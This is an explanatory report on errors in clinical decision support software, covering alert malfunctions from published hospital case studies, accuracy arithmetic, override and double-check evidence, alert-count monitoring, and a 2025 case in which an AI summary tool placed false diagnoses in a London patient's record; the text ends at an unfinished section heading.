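# Errors in clinical decision support systems and the human overrides meant to prevent harm

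## What decision support does, how it errs and where people can step in

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a warning, classification, prediction or recommendation. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, these systems date from the 1970s, when they were slow to use, poorly connected to other systems and often confined to academic research. Most now run inside the electronic health record, the program a hospital or clinic uses to store notes, test results and prescriptions. The US HITECH Act of 2009 encouraged health care organisations to adopt such technology and made decision support a criterion for certifying record systems. By 2017 more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had a record system with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet,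 the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

Prictor (2022), in *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis of flawed systems, describes decision support software as designed to support clinical decisions, not to dictate or execute them. Hospitals therefore rely on clinicians to catch bad advice. How well this works depends on the error. A doctor can reject a wrong recommendation on the screen, but has nothing to reject when the software fails to give a warning it should have given.

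### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears before the order goes through. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and see why the alert was triggered, or "fired".

A statistical prediction model estimates a probability from patterns in earlier patients' data. On a hospital ward, it can use changes in a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure over several hours to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate. The nurse sees a score, or an alert once the score passes a threshold that somebody chose. PSNet's primer describes another use, software that calculates a patient's risk of readmission and proposes services for after discharge. Many newer models use machine learning, which derives the calculation from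 examples instead of from rules written by people.

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns learned from very large collections of writing. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* evaluates a system that uses this technology to draft a patient's medical history (the anamnesis) in outpatient care, which a clinician then corrects. The draft can contain any kind of error that a written history can.

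Real products mix these designs. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes a program that uses a language model to extract facts from the record, then applies explicit rules to reach a conclusion. Most of the program's errors arose during extraction, and few in the rules.

### From the record to the clinician's action

A rule from an American medical centre shows how decision support produces advice. The rule recommends a blood test for any patient who has had a prescription for carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug whose blood level doctors check from time to time, for at least 365 days and has had no level measured in the last 365. The system takes prescriptions and test results from the patient's record, uses a list of codes to identify carbamazepine, and compares the dates. The recommendation then appears on the doctor's screen, and the doctor orders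 the test or moves on. The example comes from *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), which reports 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. The paper defines a malfunction as a case in which decision support does not work as its designers intended or expected.

**Wrong or missing data.** Software accepts a number from a badly taken blood sample or another patient's specimen as if it were correct. *Tracing the Progression of Sepsis in Critically Ill Children* names this as a limitation of its own rule-based system and proposes comparing each abnormal value with the ones before and after it. Wright and colleagues describe rules that received the words "specimen hemolyzed" in place of a potassium value, and rules that misfired after a hospital changed its internal unit of weight from pounds to kilograms. A language model may also fail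 to extract data that is in the record, as the safety-event tool did in 22 of 300 cases.

**Wrong definition.** A rule can leave out patients it should cover even when the data are right and the software follows its specification. When a new brand of carbamazepine, Equetro, came out, the medical centre added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order, but nobody added it to the rule. Doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminders, while reminders for the other brands continued. At another hospital, the expert who specified a rule for "all heparins", a family of blood thinners, listed only the unfractionated kind, so the rule left out every patient on a low-molecular-weight heparin.

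Some errors arise when software puts a correct fact in the wrong category. In a legal scenario that Prictor bases on a published American case report, a drug database has separate groups for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects. A programmer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker group includes the drugs with both effects. After a patient's heart attack, the software recommends starting a beta-blocker, although the patient already takes a drug with both effects. The clinician follows the recommendation, and in the scenario the patient dies of the double dose.

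Another error, the acute-chronic error, is classifying a new illness as long-standing or pre-existing, or the reverse. To tell new from old, software needs a baseline, an earlier value that represents the patient's usual state. If the baseline is missing or was recorded when the patient was already ill, the software can misclassify the illness even when today's measurement is correct. Language models make a related mistake with written notes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a review, cites a study in which a model flagged inactive history as a current reason to withhold treatment.

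Decision support can err by calculating the wrong result. An analyst building a chlamydia screening reminder for women aged 16 to 25 typed 10 instead of 16, and the alert fired for children. A statistical model can fail even without such a mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may confidently predict a low risk of cancer in a case unlike those in its training data.

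A language model can invent facts that appear nowhere in the record, whereas a fixed rule can only use what its developers and the record supply. The safety-event tool produced what its evaluation calls dose hallucinations in 6 of 300 cases, and the neurology review found reports of fabricated citations. The evaluation of the history-taking platform distinguishes between unsupported additions, omissions, overinterpretations (stronger clinical readings than the information allows), misclassifications and polarity errors, in which "has chest pain" becomes "has no chest pain" or the other way round.

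An alert can be correct but appear at the wrong time. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. One of the most frequent alerts correctly warned physicians that nobody had verified a newly admitted patient's home medications, but it appeared when physicians opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part.

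**Misleading display.** An alert can fire for the right patients but show the wrong text or suggest the wrong action, as happened in 14 of Wright and colleagues' 68 cases. They describe an alert that proposed adding sickle cell disease to a patient's list of problems. A doctor who disagreed could dismiss it only by choosing "Patient does not have gestational diabetes".

The most common causes in that collection were mistakes in building a correctly designed rule (14 cases), mistakes in the design itself (11), new codes that nobody added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software (10). In 33 cases an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 an alert failed to fire. These counts are not rates, since most cases reached the researchers because somebody had noticed them. Users notice a false alert far more readily than a missing one, so the true share of cases with a missing alert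 is probably higher than 18 in 68. At one hospital, an outside service that judged imaging orders stopped returning results for four days. Alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none, but nobody complained, and only automatic monitoring of the alert counts revealed the fault.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Even software that works as designed makes errors, because no test separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. Counting these errors requires comparing the system's output with a reference standard, which can be a later test, an expert reading or an outcome. A false negative is a condition the system misses, and a false positive is a condition it reports that is not there. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that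 are correct.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 160 divided by 1,140, or 14%. A clinician meets about six false alerts for every true one, although both accuracy figures sound respectable. The reason is that 10% of a very large healthy group outnumbers 80% of a small sick one. In general, where *p* is the share of patients who have the disease:

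positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If 20% of the patients had the disease, the same system would produce 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones, so two in three alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts that a developer reports from a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, therefore does not apply to a general ward, where fewer patients have it.

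Of the 8,860 patients here who triggered no alert, 8,820 (99.5%) did not have the disease. That figure offers limited reassurance, because 98% of all the patients did not have it. Lowering the alert threshold would find some of the 40 missed patients but would also produce more false alerts. The neurology review cites an extreme example of this trade-off, a test of language models on epilepsy with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 26.7%. The models missed nobody with epilepsy but wrongly labelled nearly three-quarters of the people without it.

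The reference standard also has errors. In the study of the safety-event tool, expert reviewers disagreed with one another about 28 of the 300 cases, more than the 22 in which the tool failed to extract the necessary information.

### Stops, reviews and overrides

Hospitals can place a check at several points between the advice and the patient. The examples of on-screen alerts in the table below come from *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), which examined an Australian children's hospital.

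| Point of intervention | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Information appears and the clinician carries on without responding | Red lettering sets a high-risk drug apart in a menu |
| Soft stop | An alert interrupts and the clinician can dismiss it | A pop-up reminds the doctor that a strong salt solution is for intensive care only |
| Required reason | The clinician passes a soft stop by giving a reason | An allergy alert offers a list of reasons for going ahead |
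| Hard stop | The software blocks the action | The doctor cannot sign an order without calculating a dose by weight |
| Escalation | The decision moves to someone with more expertise or authority | The block lifts after a call to a pharmacist |
| Second reviewer | Another person checks the advice or the action | A second nurse checks a dose before the patient receives it |
| Switching off | The people who run the system disable a rule | Staff turn off the influenza vaccine reminder after the season |

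Published studies use the term "hard stop" more loosely than the table does. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include most alerts that require a reason. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found both this definition and the table's among the studies it reviewed. It also found hospitals that had removed a test from the ordering menu, which restricts the doctor without any alert. Results reported for "hard stops" may therefore come from alerts that anyone could click through.

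An alert that is harder to override does more harm when its advice is wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted the degree of interruption to match the danger, but they disagreed about what makes an alert successful. Administrators wanted alerts that worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the clinicians who received them wanted alerts that changed treatment and improved outcomes.

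Most alerts do not interrupt anyone. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted 51.1 million alert events in six months at the Mayo Clinic, and 92.7% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. Decision support also does not cover every danger. Raban and colleagues studied 428 prescribing errors to which the design or use of the ordering software had contributed. Pharmacists re-entered each faulty order in a test copy of the system, which warned against or blocked 32.7% of them, with measures ranging from red lettering to a hard stop.

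Switching off a rule to protect patients from its bad advice also deprives them of its good advice. A rule can be left off through neglect, too. At one site that Wright and colleagues studied, an employee had to turn on the influenza vaccine reminder each autumn, and the reminder never ran in two separate years when that employee was on leave.

An override is a clinician's decision to act against a system's advice or dismiss its alert. Clinicians often override alerts. One widely cited estimate puts the rate for drug safety alerts at 49% to 96%, but the rate alone cannot be used to distinguish good judgement from carelessness. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, and the reasons they chose most often were that they would repeat the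 measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which are sensible steps before starting a drug.

### What an override saves and what it discards

Review also has a drawback, because reviewers can reject correct advice. In a second invented example, a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 80 are wrong and 920 are right. Reviewers reject half of the wrong advice (40 pieces) and a fifth of the right advice (184 pieces).

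| | Wrong advice | Right advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 184 | 224 |
| Accepted | 40 | 736 | 776 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The reviewers stop 40 errors and discard 184 sound recommendations. They can distinguish sound advice from wrong advice to some degree, since they reject wrong advice at two and a half times the rate of sound advice. But fewer than one in five of their rejections is correct, because sound advice is much more common. Review reduces the share of advice that is wrong from 8% to about 5%.

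The review does more good than harm if, on average, following wrong advice harms the patient more than 4.6 times as much as losing right advice (184 divided by 40). That is easily true for a drug that could kill at the wrong dose, but it may not be for a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because losing a correct warning may delay antibiotics. The harm also depends on what the clinician does after rejecting the advice. Dismissing a correct reminder does very little harm if the doctor orders the test the next morning.

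These reviewers caught 40 errors but also ignored sound advice 184 times. A study that reports only one of these counts describes only part of their work. Neither count includes patients for whom the system should have given advice but didn't.

### Too much trust and too little attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output with too little checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds in an experiment with deliberately faulty alerts.

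A system's good performance makes the problem worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, a related tendency in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. The bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, argues that clinicians easily overlook invented content for the same reason.

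Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines it as a mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and energy, so that clinicians dismiss relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. In the hospital with 10,000 patients above, a doctor who has learned that six in seven alerts are false has some reason to dismiss them quickly, and will sometimes dismiss one of the 160 true ones.

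The remedies conflict, because fewer and better alerts reduce fatigue but a system that is nearly always right gives its users less practice in questioning it.

### Why the independence of a reviewer matters

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. The chance that an error passes both equals the chance that the first reviewer misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. In the invented example, the first reviewer misses half of the 80 wrong pieces of advice, leaving 40. If the second works independently and also catches half, 20 remain. If the second misses all the same errors as the first, 40 remain despite the cost of the second review.

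The same reasoning applies to a clinician who checks software. Suppose that 30 of the 80 errors come from a false entry in the record, such as a wrong weight. A reviewer who recalculates the dose from that record will repeat the software's error, so even a careful reviewer can catch at most the other 50. A reviewer who shares the software's assumptions can also miss errors. For example, a pharmacist who works from the drug database in Prictor's scenario and assumes that the beta-blocker group is complete will approve the second beta-blocker.

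The best measurements of this come from nurses checking each other's work. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which the study calls priming. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse's check, though each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

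When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This may be because nurses paid more attention to checks they chose to do, or because of the kinds of dose they chose to check, and an observational study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also had too few independent checks, 36, to measure how well independence works. The case for independence rests mainly on the reasoning that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, which *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. According to that review, the second nurse should compare the prepared dose with the original order before hearing anything about the first nurse's check.

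For decision support, an independent check means reaching a judgement before seeing the software's output, or bringing in information the software did not have. Doctors who overrode the blood pressure alert to repeat the measurement were bringing in new information, while those who went back to the chart were mostly rereading the records the software had used. In the same study, a patient saw losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote to the doctor to say they had never taken it. The doctor agreed there had probably been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the chart.

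## Case reports of decision support that failed in use

Some of the most detailed accounts of failing decision support come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four malfunctions there through alert logs, source code, interviews and old backup tapes. Two stopped an alert from appearing and two produced false alerts. The investigators could read every part of the outpatient record system because the hospital had built it. Hospitals that buy a commercial system often cannot see the source code.

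### Two alerts that stopped

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can make the thyroid gland underactive or overactive, so the hospital wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). An alert suggested the test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year. The alert's rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

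The alert kept firing for patients who were already taking amiodarone, because their records still held the old code. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but the alert was not due until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first twelve months. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients came off the drug and others started it. In February 2013, one of the investigators was demonstrating the system and tried to trigger the alert with test patients who met its conditions, but it did not appear. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

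To estimate how many alerts were missing, the investigators fitted a linear model to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and fewer alerts on weekends. The model predicted 33,293 amiodarone alerts during the fault, but the logs contained 23,519, leaving 9,774 missing. Because one patient can trigger the same alert many times, fewer than 9,774 patients lost a reminder. The investigators did not report how many of these patients went without a thyroid test or came to harm.

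The discovery prompted the team to graph the firing history of all 201 active alerts. The graph for one lead-testing alert immediately looked wrong. Massachusetts law requires regular testing of children for lead, and this alert suggested the test for children aged 23 to 29 months who had no result from the previous six months. It abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four kept firing normally.

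The cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule after 2006. An automatic log showed changes, but a fault in the logging software made it impossible to tell what had changed or when. The investigators then compared versions of the rule restored from backup tapes made before and during the failure. Somebody had added two conditions, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated a condition with no value as false, so no child could satisfy the rule.

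The investigators suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, the analyst would have tested the other rule and found nothing wrong. The hospital had no regression testing, which re-runs tests on existing rules to check that a change has not broken them. The alert did not work for 850 days, and the estimated number of missing alerts from the model is 176,708, again far more than the number of children.

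### Two floods of false alerts

The third malfunction began with a software upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk. A programmer had tidied the code that processes reminders to make it easier to maintain, adding a command to stop variables in one part of the program from clashing with variables of the same name in another. The change was not supposed to affect the reminders, but they began appearing for patients they did not fit, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears, cholesterol screening and several drugs. Across the system, 1,240,017 alerts fired, compared with the 380,835 that the model predicted.

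In the fourth case, the rule was sound. It suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate classification service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a reboot of the server that ran this service, a database problem caused the service to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet classes. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease and no recorded reason to avoid the drugs, including those already on aspirin. A doctor who followed it without checking the medication list could have prescribed a second antiplatelet drug to someone who needed only one.

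| Alert | Fault | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Rule lacked the drug's new code | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | Programming change in an upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drug for coronary artery disease | Drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

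Users reported both floods of alerts almost at once, but the hospital took weeks to locate the failed drug service. The silent faults lasted much longer. Users' reports did not always reach the people who could act on them. The investigators were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### What chief medical information officers reported

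To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a health care organisation's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed an upgrade of the record system for at least one malfunction, and the same number blamed a change in codes or data fields. Twelve mentioned a rule that somebody had accidentally switched on or off.

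The survey cannot provide a rate for American hospitals because the sample was small and unrepresentative, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more inclined to answer. But it suggests that problems like the Brigham's are not limited to software that hospitals write themselves, since nearly everyone on the mailing list probably worked with a commercial system.

Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and 14 had noticed one while using the system themselves. Only nine had found one through ongoing tests, and only six through reports on how the alerts were performing. None was totally confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

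### Faults that begin outside the rule

In two of the four Brigham cases, the rule failed because something it depended on had changed. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two more cases of this type, both involving external systems that supplied data to the decision support. One arose from how a pharmacy system categorized drugs, and the other from a laboratory's change of instrument.

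In one case from the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues, a hospital laboratory moved to a newer thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that suggested thyroid testing did not recognise the new code, so it began suggesting tests that patients had just had. A laboratory may have no reason to think that a new test method affects alerts. The amiodarone fault also involved a code change, but it produced missing alerts. The effect depends on the code's role in the rule, because an alert disappears when the rule no longer recognises the drug that should trigger it, but fires needlessly when the rule no longer recognises the test result that should prevent it.

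The same reasoning explains most of the nine cases in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), which came from several American health care organisations. A drug's route is the way it enters or is applied to the body, such as by tablet, injection or eye drops. Many rules identify drugs through a value set, a list of codes that stand for one clinical idea such as "beta-blockers". If the people who build the list select drugs by ingredient, regardless of route, the rule treats an eye drop as equivalent to a tablet.

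| Tool | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suggesting treatment to stop smoking | Counted a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes as a stop-smoking drug | Missed alerts |
| Alert suggesting a beta-blocker for heart patients | Counted timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, as a beta-blocker for the heart | Missed alerts |
| Warning against two blood thinners at once | Ignored pairs with different routes | Missed alerts |
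| Reminder to measure cyclosporine in the blood | Included cyclosporine eye drops | False alerts |
| Reminder to monitor heart rhythm during some antibiotic treatments | Included antibiotic eye drops | False alerts |
| Warning against a second anaesthetic | Included lidocaine applied to the skin | False alerts |
| Warning about duplicate steroids | Counted steroids applied to the skin | False alerts |
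| Search for trial participants on several blood pressure drugs | Counted minoxidil for hair loss | Wrong patients included |
| Priority list for COVID-19 vaccination | Counted steroid injections into joints as long-term steroid treatment | Wrong patients included |

In the varenicline case, a correct rule went wrong without anyone editing it. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and the alert was supposed to appear for smokers who were not receiving any treatment to help them quit. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list of stop-smoking drugs. Smokers who used the spray then appeared to be in treatment already, so their doctors got no alert. One of the study's authors discovered the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray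 on Facebook and wondering whether his own hospital's lists included it.

Clinicians' comments exposed three of the false alerts. Doctors who overrode a cyclosporine reminder typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and staff who read these comments corrected the rule.

Wright and colleagues recommend that designers consider limiting each list to forms that act on the whole body, even when a drug has no other form yet, because manufacturers may introduce one later. They also suggest searching existing lists for any drug that appears in both kinds of form, which has often turned out to be an error. The blood thinner case had the opposite cause, because that organisation's system did take the route into account and ignored duplicate drugs with different routes. This is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet but dangerous for a tablet and an injection that both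 thin the blood. Wright and colleagues therefore want hospitals to set this option for each drug instead of once for the whole record system.

### A classification of malfunctions

Wright and colleagues tried to classify such cases in their 2018 collection of 68 malfunctions, whose most frequent causes appear earlier in this report. They conducted 92 interviews at five organisations, surveyed experts, examined alert counts from four organisations and read override comments from one. They gathered 82 cases and dropped 14 that lacked detail or were unrelated to decision support. They then grouped the remaining cases over several rounds, producing a taxonomy that classifies every case along four axes.

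The first axis is the cause of the failure. Causes include mistakes in design and construction, missing codes and defects in the record software. In seven cases, a rule failed during a move between computer environments. Hospitals usually write a rule in one copy of the record system, test it in a second and then transfer it to the live system. An analyst might transfer the rule but forget the list of drugs it relies on, or accidentally transfer a rule that nobody has finished testing. Several organisations had to rebuild every rule by hand in each copy, and some had policies against testing in the live system, so they could not easily tell whether a rule that had passed its earlier tests still worked there.

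Six cases arose from unexpected values, four from failed outside services, three from a mismatch between an alert's text and its logic, and two from switching a rule on or off by mistake. In the last case, an analyst changed a shared definition of coronary artery disease to fix one rule and broke another that used it.

The second axis is how the malfunction was discovered. Users reported 37 of the 68, and reviews of alert counts uncovered 17. Override comments revealed five more. In one of these, doctors kept dismissing an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients, leaving comments such as "Patient already received insulin", and an investigation showed that the rule failed to detect some earlier doses. Testing accounted for only five cases, but this is a poor measure of how well testing works because the researchers generally left out faults that hospitals had found and corrected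 before an alert went live.

The third axis is when the failure began. Thirty-seven rules had never worked correctly in the live system, including a pneumonia vaccine reminder for adults that fired only for children. The other 31 worked at first and failed later. A later failure may be detectable as a change in the alert count, but a rule that was wrong from the start has no normal period for comparison.

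The fourth axis is the effect on the alert. It covers false alerts, missing alerts, alerts with the wrong text or action, and three cases in which an alert fired correctly but slowed the record system. One of these alerts searched for high blood pressure readings so inefficiently that it sometimes delayed everything else in the system.

The fault in the Brigham's amiodarone alert shows how the axes combine. A new code caused it, it was discovered during a demonstration, it began after the rule went live, and it led to missing alerts. The researchers considered adding an axis for the effect on patients but had too little information. The taxonomy can therefore help a hospital decide where to look for faults, but it doesn't show which faults cause the most harm.

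### Finding faults by counting alerts

Firing-rate monitoring depends less on complaints. The hospital counts how often each alert fires per day, week or month and looks for unintended jumps, drops or gaps. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried this at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital with a widely used commercial system. The study covered 226 rules over five years, for a total of 8,300 alert-months, where one alert-month is one alert in use for one month.

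An expert looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 suspicious patterns. The researchers then searched the records of rule changes and talked to the analysts, pharmacists and clinicians involved. They found that four patterns were malfunctions and eight reflected expected changes. They could not explain the other nine, partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule with each edit. No user or analyst had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study.

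Three of the four failures had silenced an alert. One alert was supposed to direct doctors who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to a set of orders that recorded who was managing the treatment. The designers had placed a dummy entry for enoxaparin in the drug menu to trigger the alert. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy created a new menu with the real drug entry, which did not trigger it. The number of alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10.

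Another alert reminded staff in a blood cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the hospital discontinued the "department" it was attached to. Such departments are used for scheduling and billing, and one can disappear without any visible change to the clinic. Nobody switched on the third, an influenza vaccine alert, for two seasons.

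The fourth malfunction, which remains partly unexplained, involved an alert that suggested antiplatelet drugs for patients with coronary artery disease. In October 2010, somebody expanded the list of drugs that would suppress the alert, which should have reduced the number of alerts. Instead, the number at least doubled from that day, and it later fell back for no known reason.

Looking at hundreds of graphs takes time, so the researchers also tested an automatic method, statistical process control. It calculates the average count and draws limits on both sides of it. On the type of chart they used, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. An alert that fires 100 times a month on average therefore has a standard deviation of 10, and a month below 70 or above 130 lies more than three standard deviations away. One such month was enough to flag a rule. The software also flagged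 a rule if

- two of three consecutive counts were more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side;
- eight or more consecutive counts fell on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts rose or fell steadily.

The method suited only the 154 rules with a stable enough history. These included 19 of the 21 rules whose patterns the expert had found suspicious, and the software flagged 18 of those 19, a sensitivity of 95%. It also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, so its positive predictive value was 29% (18 of 62).

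Both figures measure agreement with the expert's visual judgment, which served as the reference standard, rather than how many real malfunctions the software found. Its tests flagged three of the four confirmed malfunctions. The fourth, in an influenza rule whose normal pattern is seasonal, was found only from the graphs. If those three were the only real malfunctions among the 62 flagged rules, about one flag in 21 was right. The true share could be higher, because several patterns remained unexplained and the researchers did not investigate the 44 additional flags. A hospital that used the method as it stood would have had to examine 40% of the rules covered.

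Kassakian and colleagues expect monitoring to work better in real time, when staff still remember what they recently changed. It would still miss a rule that has been wrong since it was introduced, or one that fires at the usual rate but shows the wrong text. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is easy to mistake for a change in prescribing. A steady alert count would not reveal drift either, which is the loss of accuracy in a prediction model as patients or medical practice change.

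Testing covers some of these gaps. The Brigham investigators recommend testing old and new rules in the live system after every change to decision support and every major upgrade, and having someone other than the rule's author do it.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Most case reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they give no denominator, such as the number of rules in use or how long they ran. For the 2018 collection, nobody counted how many rules the participating sites had or how many of them worked.

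Adding the published cases together would not help, because the collections overlap. Two of the 2018 examples match Brigham cases: a lead-screening rule that an analyst accidentally disabled and a drug classification service that failed after maintenance. The study of medication routes drew partly on the same database. The influenza alert in Oregon also closely resembles one in the 2018 collection, including the detail that an employee was on leave in both seasons, and Kassakian is an author of both papers.

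The Oregon study comes closest to giving a malfunction rate because it covered every rule of one type that was still active. Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months would mean a little over one a year at a hospital with 200 such alerts. If all nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions, the figure would be nearly four a year. Even that could be too low, because a rule that never worked properly might have a steady graph. The estimate also comes from one hospital and leaves out alerts supplied by outside companies, such as drug interaction warnings.

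A malfunction rate would still not measure harm, because a missing reminder to test a child for lead matters little if the paediatrician orders the test anyway. To measure harm, researchers would have to find the patients whose alerts failed to appear and compare their care with that of similar patients whose alerts did appear.

### A false summary in a London patient's record

In a 2025 case, a human reviewer noticed a language model's error. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune report, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London who received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He had never been diagnosed with diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. When he said he was not diabetic,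 they looked through his record together and found AI-written summaries.

The man then requested his full medical record. The entry that had added diabetes to it was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is Anima Health's tool for drafting summaries of documents that arrive at general practices and suggesting codes for the patient's record. The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which it did not mention. Instead, it described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to probable angina from coronary artery disease, and listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late the previous year, along with medications and their doses. The man said none of this was true, and other medical records that Fortune reviewed supported his account.

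In effect, the summary replaced an acute illness with two chronic ones. This was more than an ordinary acute-chronic error, because the summary bore no relation to the patient's condition. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The address could have come from a sample letter, so the tool may have summarised placeholder text, or it may have invented everything. The published account does not make clear which happened, and Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions.

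Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, said the practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and called the incident a "one-off case of human error". By his account, the employee responsible for summaries had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He said Anima's product only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before the practice acts on or files it.

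If that account is right, the reviewer recognised that the summary was false, but the correction did not replace the draft. Reminding staff to read more carefully would not prevent a repeat, but software might if it deleted the original draft once someone had edited it, or asked for confirmation before filing an unedited one.

Noble's explanation also omits the first error, which the software made. Another health service employee told Fortune that such human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, because the false entry required both a bad draft and a failure to replace it. Nolan's report gives no figures for how many summaries Annie drafts or how often staff have to correct them, so readers cannot check whether the case was a one-off.

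The false diagnosis had already led to a screening invitation, apparently because the summary had entered the record as fact. The error came to light because the nurse asked the patient about it and so got information that was not in the record. The patient, a young man with no long-term illness, could answer confidently, but the same health service employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise that something was wrong.

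## Checks against later blood tests: acute or chronic kidney disease

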